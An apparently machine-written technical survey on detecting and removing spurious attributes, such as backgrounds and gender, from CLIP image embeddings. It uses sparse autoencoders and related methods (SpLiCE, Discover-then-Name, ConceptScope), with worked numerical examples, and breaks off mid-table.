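# Finding Spurious Features in CLIP Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders, Without Labels

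## CLIP embeddings, spurious attributes and sparse autoencoders

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and text into vectors of the same length, so that a program can measure how well a picture matches a caption. People use it to sort and search images without training a new classifier for each task. But an image's background can mislead it. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports that when CLIP chose between the captions "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", its accuracy was 94.8% for landbirds on land but 53.4% for landbirds on water.

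The water background is a spurious attribute. An attribute is any property of images that people can name. It is spurious when it goes with a class in some data but does not define that class, so that a classifier relying on it fails once the association changes. The shape of the bird is a core attribute, because it does define the class. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, a group being all the images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute. CLIP's accuracy on each, from the same source, looks like this:

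| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 94.8% | 53.4% |
| Waterbird | 50.7% | 92.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest group accuracy in such a table, here 50.7% for waterbirds on land. It equals $\min_{g \in G} \mathrm{Acc}_g$, where $G$ is the set of groups.

CLIP turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, that mixes bird and background together, so no single entry stands for either. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a short list of active components, called latents, some of which correspond to things people can name. If one latent stands for water and another for the shape of the bird, it should be possible to remove the water and keep the bird. It is harder to know which latents to remove, and how much human labelling is needed to identify them.

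### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up as tests of spurious correlation. The first, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasted onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The 95/5 split implies roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land.

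CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training shares. The four accuracies in the table above have a simple mean of about 73%, but a weighted average of about 92%. The two rare groups together carry about 5% of the weight, so a classifier could get all of those images wrong and still average about 95%. Later papers do not always say which average they use, so comparing averages across papers is risky. Worst-group accuracy is safer to compare because it does not depend on the weighting.

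Sagawa and colleagues also measured how much training with group labels improves worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. When they labelled the group of every training image, minimised the loss of the worst-off group and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

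Unlike classifiers trained on Waterbirds, CLIP was never exposed to the dataset's 95/5 split, so any association it has between lakes and waterbirds came from its own training data.

### From captions to zero-shot classification

That training data was captioned images from the web, more than 400 million pairs according to You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the first produces image embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$ and the second produces text embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$, all scaled to length one. The likelihood that image $i$ belongs with caption $j$ is

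$$\frac{\exp(\beta\, v_i^\top u_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, v_i^\top u_k)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model distinguishes good matches from poor ones. Training pushes this number up for the true pairs, which pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.

This procedure does nothing to separate the bird from the lake. *SAGE* (2025) traces the bias to what captions leave out. The caption for a picture of a landbird in a forest usually mentions the bird but not the forest. If most pictures with that caption show land, the land predicts the caption as well as the bird does, and training does not favor either one.

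Zero-shot classification means giving an image the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding, with no training for the task. Someone writes one prompt per class, for CelebA a short caption that mentions dark hair and another that mentions blonde hair, and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector $p_c$. Closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The probability of class $c$ for an image $x$ with embedding $e$ is then

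$$P(c \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}_c\left(\cos(e, p_c)/\tau\right)$$

with $\tau$ a small constant called the temperature. Suppose the cosine is 0.26 for "waterbird" and 0.24 for "landbird", and $\tau$ is 0.01. The scores are 26 and 24, and the softmax turns them into 88% for waterbird. A background therefore has to move the cosine by only a few hundredths to change the answer.

The baseline figures for later comparisons come from *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026), which introduced a removal method called DIAL. The figures are for the CLIP variant ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that reads an image in patches of 14 by 14 pixels, trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 83.72% on average and 31.93% on the worst group. The worst-group accuracy is below the 50% expected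 from guessing between two classes, so the background outweighs the bird for that group. On CelebA, the same model's accuracy was 81.20% on average and 73.35% on the worst group, a much smaller gap.

These numbers are specific to one set of weights. Using OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution, You et al. measured 54.44% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds without debiasing, which is more than 20 points higher. A method's gain over its own baseline is therefore more informative than its final score.

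In the same paper, You et al. also froze CLIP's encoders and retrained only the last layer, the projection that produces the embedding. Using group labels and the worst-group training objective of Sagawa et al., they raised accuracy from 54.44% to 90.82%, so the features just before that layer already carry enough information to identify the bird. When they plotted the embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions, the points separated by background rather than by class. Such plots can distort distances, so the retraining result is stronger evidence, but both results are consistent with an embedding that encodes class and background, with background more prominent.

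### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes an embedding $e$ with $d$ entries, expands it into a much longer vector $z$ with $l$ entries, and rebuilds the embedding from that:

$$z = \mathrm{act}(W_{enc}\, e + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The network learns the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. Each entry $z_j$ is a latent, and the activation function $\mathrm{act}$ sets most latents to zero. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. For scale, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on embeddings from a smaller CLIP model.

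Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the embedding and its rebuilt version, subject to some pressure towards sparsity:

$$L = \lVert e - \hat e \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

Here $S(z)$ is a penalty on latent activity and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some variants instead enforce sparsity through the activation function. Without either, a network with more latents than embedding dimensions could copy its input in infinitely many ways, and nothing would make one latent correspond to one property. The loss is computed from embeddings alone, without labels.

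The variants differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

- An L1 SAE adds the sum of the absolute activations to the loss, which also shrinks the activations that survive.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so that $k$ holds only on average and a complicated image can use more than a plain one.
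- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE adds up reconstruction losses at several nested levels, so that a small set of latents must already rebuild the embedding roughly and larger sets fill in the detail.

A made-up example with three-dimensional embeddings and four latents shows the mechanism. Let the embedding of a landbird over water be $e = (0.6,\ 0.48,\ 0.64)$. Let the encoder, without biases, score each latent by the dot product of $e$ with that latent's decoder direction, and use TopK with $k = 2$.

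| Latent | Decoder direction | Dot product with $e$ | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird shape | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Waterbird shape | (0, 1, 0) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Water background | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Forest background | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.15 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $0.6 \times (1, 0, 0) + 0.8 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.6,\ 0.48,\ 0.64)$, which equals $e$. The waterbird-shape latent had a score of 0.48, although the picture contains no waterbird, because its direction overlaps with that of water. TopK set this score to zero. If the activation function had kept every positive score, the reconstruction would have been $(0.6,\ 0.96,\ 0.64)$ and the loss would have been 0.23 instead of zero.

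Now let the text embedding of "landbird" be $(1, 0, 0)$ and that of "waterbird" be $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. Their cosines with $e$ are 0.60 and 0.77, so zero-shot classification wrongly predicts waterbird. Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero and decoding again. Ablating the water latent corrects the error, because the reconstruction becomes $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which has the same direction as the "landbird" embedding.

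Orthogonal projection, the other common way to remove a property, subtracts the embedding's whole component along a chosen direction, whichever latents it came from. For this image, the result is the same as ablation because landbird shape and water are at right angles. The results differ for a waterbird on water. If waterbird shape is active at 0.5 and water at 0.7, ablating water leaves the bird's contribution at length 0.5, while projecting out the water direction reduces it to 0.4. Projection removes water more thoroughly, but it also removes part of the bird's contribution.

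The example simplifies an important point by giving the latents names. A trained SAE provides only numbered latents and their directions. Naming latent 3 "water background" is a separate step, and so is deciding that water is spurious and bird shape is not.

### Measuring bias in image retrieval

Some papers test debiasing on search rather than classification. The program ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a query such as "a photo of a nurse", takes the top few hundred, and counts how an attribute like gender is distributed among them. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, compare that distribution, $\hat P$, with the distribution in the whole collection, $P$, using two measures:

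$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_a \hat P(a) \ln \frac{\hat P(a)}{P(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{MaxSkew} = \max_a\, \ln \frac{\hat P(a)}{P(a)}$$

KL divergence adds up the mismatch over all values of the attribute, while MaxSkew measures only the most over-represented value. Both are zero when the attribute's values occur in the same proportions in the retrieved images as in the collection.

If a collection is 40% men and 60% women, and a query returns 100 men and 400 women, the retrieved shares are 20% and 80%. The KL divergence is then $0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) \approx 0.092$, and MaxSkew is $\ln(0.8/0.6) \approx 0.288$. Bărbălau and colleagues measured similar values for unmodified CLIP on CelebA, with a KL divergence of 0.114 and a MaxSkew of 0.294 for gender in the top 500 images.

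Yalavarthi and colleagues use a second definition of MaxSkew, which compares the retrieved images with an even split rather than with the collection. Under this definition, the same query scores $\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.470, and a search that returned exactly the collection's 40% and 60% would still score 0.182. Values from the two definitions are comparable only if the collection is evenly split.

A search that ignored the query and returned random images would also get a low score, close to zero. Gerych and colleagues, and later Bărbălau and colleagues, therefore report worst-group ROC-AUC as well. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image of the right class ranks above a randomly chosen image of the wrong one. The worst-group version is this chance for the group where it is lowest.

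Each score also covers only one attribute. When Gerych and colleagues removed gender from hair-colour queries on FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race, gender and age, the KL divergence for race rose from 0.606 to 0.837, which the gender score alone would not have shown.

### What "without labels" can mean

Papers in this field describe their methods as "label-free", "zero-shot" or "without annotations". These phrases cover at least five different kinds of labeling work that a method can avoid, and a method can avoid one kind but still require the others. All of these methods start from a pretrained CLIP model, so they depend on the captions used to train it.

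- No attribute label per image. Nobody has marked each picture as "land" or "water". The method of Gerych and colleagues adjusts the text embedding of a query at the moment of use and retrains nothing, but it needs a reference set of images with such marks.

- No class labels. Nobody has marked each picture as "landbird" or "waterbird". Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that a method needing these contradicts the principle of zero-shot classification. The usual substitute is the pseudo-label, CLIP's own zero-shot prediction. Pseudo-labels are free, but they are wrong most often in exactly the groups that the method is supposed to help.

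- No name for the attribute. Nobody has said that background, or gender, is the thing to remove. Typing the words "male" and "female" takes seconds, so it is tempting to count this as no supervision at all. But the words carry a human judgement that gender should not affect the answer, and that judgement may be the most valuable input the method gets. A language model that suggests likely spurious attributes supplies the same kind of information by another route.

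- No labelled data for tuning. Nearly every method has settings, such as how many latents to remove and how strongly. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set uses both class and attribute labels for that set, even if training used neither. You and colleagues are a case in point. The subtitle of their paper promises group robustness "without Annotations", and their training does run without group labels, though it uses class labels. They then keep the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which nobody can compute without group labels. Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned on a balanced validation set, warned that tuning on a skewed one would probably be harder and noisier.

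- No further data for training the SAE. An SAE needs no labels, but it does need embeddings of a great many images. Bărbălau and colleagues used about 37 million, and they count it as a limitation that every new CLIP model requires a new SAE. Downloading an SAE that someone else has trained saves the computation. The dictionary still depends on the images that person chose, and a property that was rare among them may have no latent of its own.

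## From a fixed word list to a learned dictionary: SpLiCE and the first SAEs on CLIP

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) break up CLIP embeddings without training an SAE. Their method, SpLiCE, runs each word in a long list through CLIP's text encoder, then searches for a handful of words whose embeddings add up to the embedding of a given image. The components don't need to be named afterwards, because each one is already a word.

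### Writing an image as a sum of words

The list has the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates (pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases that add little beyond their two individual words.

Text embeddings cannot directly stand in for parts of an image embedding, because CLIP puts images and texts in two separate regions of the space. This is known as the modality gap. In MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions, two random photographs have an average cosine of about 0.3, and so do two random captions, but a photograph and a caption average about zero. Adding up text embeddings with positive weights therefore does not lead to the images. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding $\mu_{img}$ from each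 image embedding $e$, and the average word embedding $\mu_{con}$ from each word embedding $u_i$, and rescales both to length one:

$$\tilde e = \frac{e - \mu_{img}}{\lVert e - \mu_{img} \rVert_2}, \qquad c_i = \frac{u_i - \mu_{con}}{\lVert u_i - \mu_{con} \rVert_2}$$

After centring, the average cosine similarity is about zero both within and between the image and text embeddings. Centring could also remove content, so Bhalla and colleagues checked by decomposing the average image embedding. They got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly describe web photographs in general.

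With the word vectors $c_i$ as the columns of a matrix $C$, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ by solving

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - \tilde e \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

This has the same form as the loss of an L1 SAE, but the decoder directions are fixed, so only the weights can change. A solver has to find those weights separately for each image, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its activations in one step. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was usually 0.2 to 0.3, which gave 5 to 20 words per image. SpLiCE does not allow negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning and CLIP does not place opposites in opposite directions. Even after centring, the embeddings of a word and the same word with "not" in front have an average cosine similarity of 0.61.

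The rebuilt embeddings keep most of the information used in zero-shot classification. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, accuracy was 66% with the rebuilt embeddings and 67% with the originals, though on the object dataset VOC 2007 it fell from 92% to 83%. However, the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals in cosine similarity than embeddings built from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is non-semantic, such as lighting and camera position. Some of it may instead be content that the word list cannot express.

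### What the word weights show, and what editing them does

CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small images in 100 classes, including "man" and "woman". When Bhalla and colleagues combined the word weights over each class, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common words for "woman". The only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They looked at the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

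The SpLiCE paper describes this as detecting bias without labels. The method needs no attribute labels, but it used class labels to sort the images into "man" and "woman", and a person had to recognise that swimwear does not define a woman.

The same calculation also finds the correlation that Sagawa and colleagues built into Waterbirds. In the training images, the average weight on "bamboo" is 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test images, where the backgrounds are balanced, the averages are 0.010 and 0.008. But the words reflect CLIP's associations, which can differ from what is in a picture. For the ImageNet class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh strongest word, although every photograph showed a real person.

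SpLiCE can also edit an embedding by setting the weights of chosen words to zero. Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the embeddings of CelebA images and tested whether a classifier could still detect glasses and gender. On Waterbirds, they removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". A linear probe here is a linear classifier trained on the word weights.

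| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, glasses, zero-shot | 88% | 69% |
| CelebA, gender, zero-shot | 97% | 96% |
| CelebA, glasses, linear probe | 88% | 59% |
| CelebA, gender, linear probe | 89% | 85% |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on land, linear probe | 98% | 97% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, linear probe | 48% | 60% |

The CelebA edit removed much of the information about glasses but little about gender. But if the test images are evenly split, 69% is well above chance, so other words in the list probably still carry some information about glasses.

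The Waterbirds edit raised accuracy by 12 points for waterbirds on land. Training used class labels for the probe but no group labels, and a person who knew that land backgrounds were the problem chose the words. "Bamboo" was a good choice because the dataset's land scenes include bamboo forests. Bhalla and colleagues give results only for the two groups on land, so the effect on landbirds over water is unknown.

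### Learning the directions first and naming them later

A method that uses a fixed word list can only find concepts on that list. Many ImageNet classes are animals whose names don't fit into one or two common words, such as the red-breasted merganser. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the list, accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly. Adding words works if someone knows which ones are missing, but it doesn't help with a spurious attribute that nobody has thought of or that people rarely mention in captions.

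An SAE learns decoder directions that best reconstruct the image embeddings, and words are used only after training. However, when Bhalla and colleagues used an older algorithm to learn a dictionary from MSCOCO images, it did worse than the word list on zero-shot classification. An SAE may still be useful because it may find properties that the list has no word for.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on the image embeddings of a CLIP model with 1,024 embedding dimensions. The images came from CC3M, a set of captioned web pictures, but the training ignored the captions. To name the latents, they embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder $T$. A latent $j$ with decoder direction $d_j$ gets the nearest word in this vocabulary $V$:

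$$\mathrm{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\ \cos(d_j, T(v))$$

CLIP learned to place images near their captions, so if a latent stands for one thing, its direction should resemble the embedding of the word a caption would use for that thing. Naming latents this way takes little compute, and nobody has to look at the images that activate each latent most, which is the other common method.

In one impressive result, a latent named "asleep" was most active for sleeping animals of several species, in datasets the SAE was not trained on. But Rao and colleagues chose their examples from latents with a high cosine similarity to their names, so these examples are weak evidence about a typical latent.

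### Whether a latent responds to one thing

A name can only be right if the latent responds to one thing in the first place. Researchers call such a latent monosemantic. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for this that uses no text. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, according to DINOv2, a separate vision model. If $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the DINOv2 embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, and $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is the weighted average

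$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the summed weights. With that formula, a latent active on only a few images could never score close to 1, so the reported scores fit the weighted average that the paper describes in words.

Suppose a latent has activation 1 on each of two photographs of parrots, which have a similarity of 0.9, and activation 0.2 on a photograph of a ruler, which has a similarity of 0.05 to each parrot photograph. The parrot pair gets weight 1 and the two parrot–ruler pairs get 0.2 each. The score is $(0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01)/1.4 \approx 0.66$, compared with 0.9 without the ruler.

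To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 images. Each set contained the images that most activated one latent or one entry of the original embedding. They asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on the same thing. The study used 71 annotators and 1,000 pairs of sets, and took the majority of three answers for each pair. People agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. When the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, close to guessing. For differences of 0.8 to 0.9, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix.

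The next table gives the scores for Matryoshka SAEs trained on the final embeddings of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, with about 20 active latents per image. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction captures.

| Number of latents, relative to embedding entries | Best score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
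| 1× | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 4× | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 64× | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

Even in an SAE no wider than the embedding, about 90% of the latents improve on the original entries, so the gain comes partly from sparsity and not only from having more latents. But the paper's main table reports only each SAE's best latent, and the averages are far lower. A score of 1.00 also requires images whose DINOv2 embeddings are practically identical, so a latent with that score seems more likely to detect near-duplicate photographs than a general property.

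The score also favors narrow latents, which is a problem for spurious attributes such as backgrounds and gender because they are broad. A gull on a lake and a canoe on a lake share a water background but look different overall, so a good water latent could get a low score. The paper's own results are consistent with this. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with levels sized to match the ranks of the species tree. The three latents at the broadest level had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for those at the most detailed level.

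### How much of the embedding the SAE keeps

With 20 active latents per image, these SAEs lose between a fifth and a third of the variance. Using fewer makes the latents more monosemantic but loses more variance. At the narrowest width, one active latent per image explains 31.3% of the variance. Ablating a latent and then classifying the decoded embedding therefore removes the unexplained variance along with the attribute.

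Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a different compromise. They nest levels by activation strength, whereas the Matryoshka SAEs of Pach and colleagues nest fixed groups of latents. During training, their SAE rebuilds each embedding from its 64 strongest latents, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144, and adds up the losses. One version weights the losses equally, and the other gives more weight to the sparser levels. After training, they drop the limit, so every latent with a positive score stays active. Later debiasing methods reuse their trained models.

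On ImageNet images, the sparser version of the Matryoshka SAE left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.997 with the original embeddings. A linear classifier predicted the same class from the original and reconstructed embeddings 98.7% of the time with the Matryoshka SAE and 93.0% of the time with the TopK SAE.

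The drawback is a long list of components. In the sparser version, 82.9% of the latents are zero for a typical image, which leaves about 1,050 active, more than the 768 entries in the embedding itself. The equal-weight version has about 1,550 active. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the weak activations mainly help the reconstruction and carry little meaning, in which case the strongest few dozen could still serve as a readable summary. But having many weak latents could make it harder to remove an attribute, because each may hold a trace of it.

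The SAE also fits images better than text. The sparser version, trained on images, left 6.0% of the variance in caption embeddings unexplained, over eight times as much as for image embeddings. This matters for any method that applies an image-trained SAE to a prompt.

### Whether the name fits

Nearest-word naming always returns a word, even when no word fits, so a latent's name alone is not evidence that the latent means that word. A cosine higher than chance would produce might be evidence. If word embeddings pointed evenly in all directions of a 1,024-dimensional space, the cosine between a random direction and any one word would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03, and the best of 20,000 words would reach about 0.13 by chance. Real word embeddings are not evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide. A proper control would name random directions in the same way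 and compare the cosines.

High cosines can also mislead. In the made-up example from the first section, the water latent had the direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and the text embedding of "waterbird" was $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$, which gives a cosine of 0.96. The latent for a waterbird's shape, $(0, 1, 0)$, has a cosine of only 0.80 with the same embedding. If the vocabulary had no entry for "water", the water latent would get the name "waterbird", and anyone reading the names would keep this background feature as a core attribute. The same could happen in CLIP wherever a class name's embedding also encodes the class's usual background.

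Rao and colleagues showed that the names given to latents depend heavily on the vocabulary. Two of their latents were both named "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each latent got the right name. When they instead removed the word for bridge, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge. The latents themselves hadn't changed, but someone reading "lisbon" would look for the wrong thing.

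They also ran an internal survey of 15 latents, five each with high, middling and low cosines to their names, and received 22 responses. Respondents saw 12 highly activating images per latent and rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The latents did better than entries of the original embedding. But latents with lower cosines were less consistent, and those in the lowest group, which represents about a quarter of the dictionary, did poorly. Some other latents were consistent but had the wrong name. Fifteen latents are too few for precise rates, though the result is in the expected direction.

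Zaigrajew and colleagues applied stricter checks, using the vocabulary from SpLiCE. They allowed one word per latent and accepted a name only if its cosine similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the runner-up. In their sparser SAE, 140 of the 6,144 latents (2.3%) passed. One was named "smile", with a cosine similarity of 0.59, and the images and captions that activated it most were both about smiling. Larger dictionaries did not help, and with 24,576 latents, 121 passed.

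The 2.3% is probably too low, because the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a latent that clearly means blue would fail the runner-up test. The cosine threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's input bias, a constant vector, from the word embeddings before comparing them with decoder directions. Each word's best cosine was then typically around 0.1, with the highest at 0.15 to 0.2, so nothing would have passed the threshold. More than 95% of the words still kept the same best latent. This suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the cosine values, and that a threshold from one SAE may not suit another.

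When the word is known in advance, a named latent may not be the best detector for it. Rao and colleagues compared their latents with the human labels in SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes, using the Jaccard index (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either). The latents scored 18.3 out of 100, while searching with CLIP for the attribute's name scored 22.0.

Changing a latent and observing the effect is a stronger test than reading its name. Pach and colleagues did this with LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder. They trained an SAE on an inner layer of that encoder, forced one latent at a time to a high activation, and prompted LLaVA to describe an image in one word. The average similarity between the answer and the images that activate the latent most rose from 0.211 to 0.263. Random pairs of images and class names average 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283,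 so raising a latent largely shifted the answer toward the content of its top images. This tests the latent against its images rather than its nearest word, but a name could be tested the same way.

Rao and colleagues tested names more directly, on a version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird is on land and every training waterbird is on water. They trained a linear classifier on the latents, using class labels, and kept the five most heavily weighted latents for each class. Then they sorted the ten names by hand. "Sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" counted as birds, and "forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" did not. The accuracies were:

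| Group | All ten latents | Bird latents only | Non-bird latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird latents raised worst-group accuracy by 13.8 points. This required no group labels, but it did require class labels and a person to judge ten names. With only the non-bird latents, accuracy on the two rare groups fell far below chance, so those latents did follow the background.

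The names did not have to be accurate for this to work. "Clic" describes nothing in a landscape, but the person only had to decide that it is not a bird. "Canoeing" is probably also wrong. In another of the paper's experiments, it was the strongest latent for a photograph of a lagoon with no canoe, so it may respond to calm water. Sorting it under "not a bird" was still correct, but someone who searched the dictionary for "lake" to remove water backgrounds could miss it.

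## ConceptScope: finding biased attributes in a labelled image dataset

Rao and colleagues needed a person to read the names of ten latents and pick out the ones for birds. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates this step. It takes a dataset with class labels and searches each class for latents that are common in the images but that CLIP does not need to match those images to the class name. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of leatherback turtle images show a beach and only 15% show the turtle underwater, so the beach is a likely spurious attribute for that class.

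### Locating a latent in the image

Most of the SAEs in the previous section take one embedding per image as input, but Choi and Lim trained theirs on vectors from inside the image encoder. CLIP ViT-L/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes one vector per patch at each layer, plus one for the whole image. Their L1 SAE has 32,768 latents and reconstructs each of the 257 vectors that come out of layer 23, the second-to-last layer. They trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, without the class labels.

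Each latent has an activation for every patch, so a program can locate the region of the image where the latent is active and cover it. The latent's activation for the whole image is the average of its activations over all 257 vectors.

Choi and Lim dropped about 90% of the latents. Some never had an activation above 0.5 on any training image. Others had an average activation above 0.1 and were active in so many images that they seemed to mean nothing in particular. The second filter could also remove a real attribute that is very common, such as daylight. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, named the remaining 3,103 latents from their five most activating images, for about $7 in total. The names are only for human readers and aren't used in the next steps, so a wrong name cannot put a latent in the wrong category.

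### Sorting latents into target, context and bias

For each class $y$, ConceptScope takes the 20 latents with the highest average activation and 128 random training images. It makes two altered copies of each image $x$. In $x_{-c}$, the region where latent $c$ is active is covered, and in $x_c$ everything else is. It then measures the cosine similarity of all three versions with the text embedding $t_y$ of the class name, and averages two ratios over the images:

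$$N(c,y) = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{\cos(x, t_y)}{\cos(x_{-c}, t_y)}, \qquad S(c,y) = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{\cos(x_c, t_y)}{\cos(x, t_y)}$$

The first ratio, necessity ($N$), is above 1 when covering the region makes the image match the class name less well. The second, sufficiency ($S$), is close to 1 or higher when the region alone matches the class name about as well as the whole image does, or better. The alignment score is their average, $A = (N + S)/2$.

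Choi and Lim illustrate this with ImageNet's freight car class. The cosine was 0.25 for the whole image, 0.20 with the train covered and 0.27 with only the train visible. These values give a necessity of 1.25, a sufficiency of 1.08 and an alignment score of about 1.17. Covering the railroad tracks or the graffiti hardly changed the cosine, and keeping only those regions lowered it.

A latent is a target concept, roughly a core attribute, if its alignment score is at least $\mu_y + \alpha\sigma_y$, where $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in class $y$. All other latents are context concepts. Choi and Lim chose $\alpha$ using the silhouette score, which measures how well a threshold separates two clusters and needs no attribute labels. On average over six datasets, $\alpha = 0$ was best and $\alpha = 1$ was only slightly worse.

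The last step uses frequency to identify bias concepts among a class's context concepts. A latent's strength in a class is its average activation over the class's images. A context concept is a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the class's context concepts.

Here is a made-up example for the class "waterbird", in which every image has a cosine of 0.25 with the class name:

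| Latent | Cosine, region covered | Cosine, region only | Necessity | Sufficiency | Alignment | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's body | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Bill | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Water | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Boats | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Rocks | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
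| Sky | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

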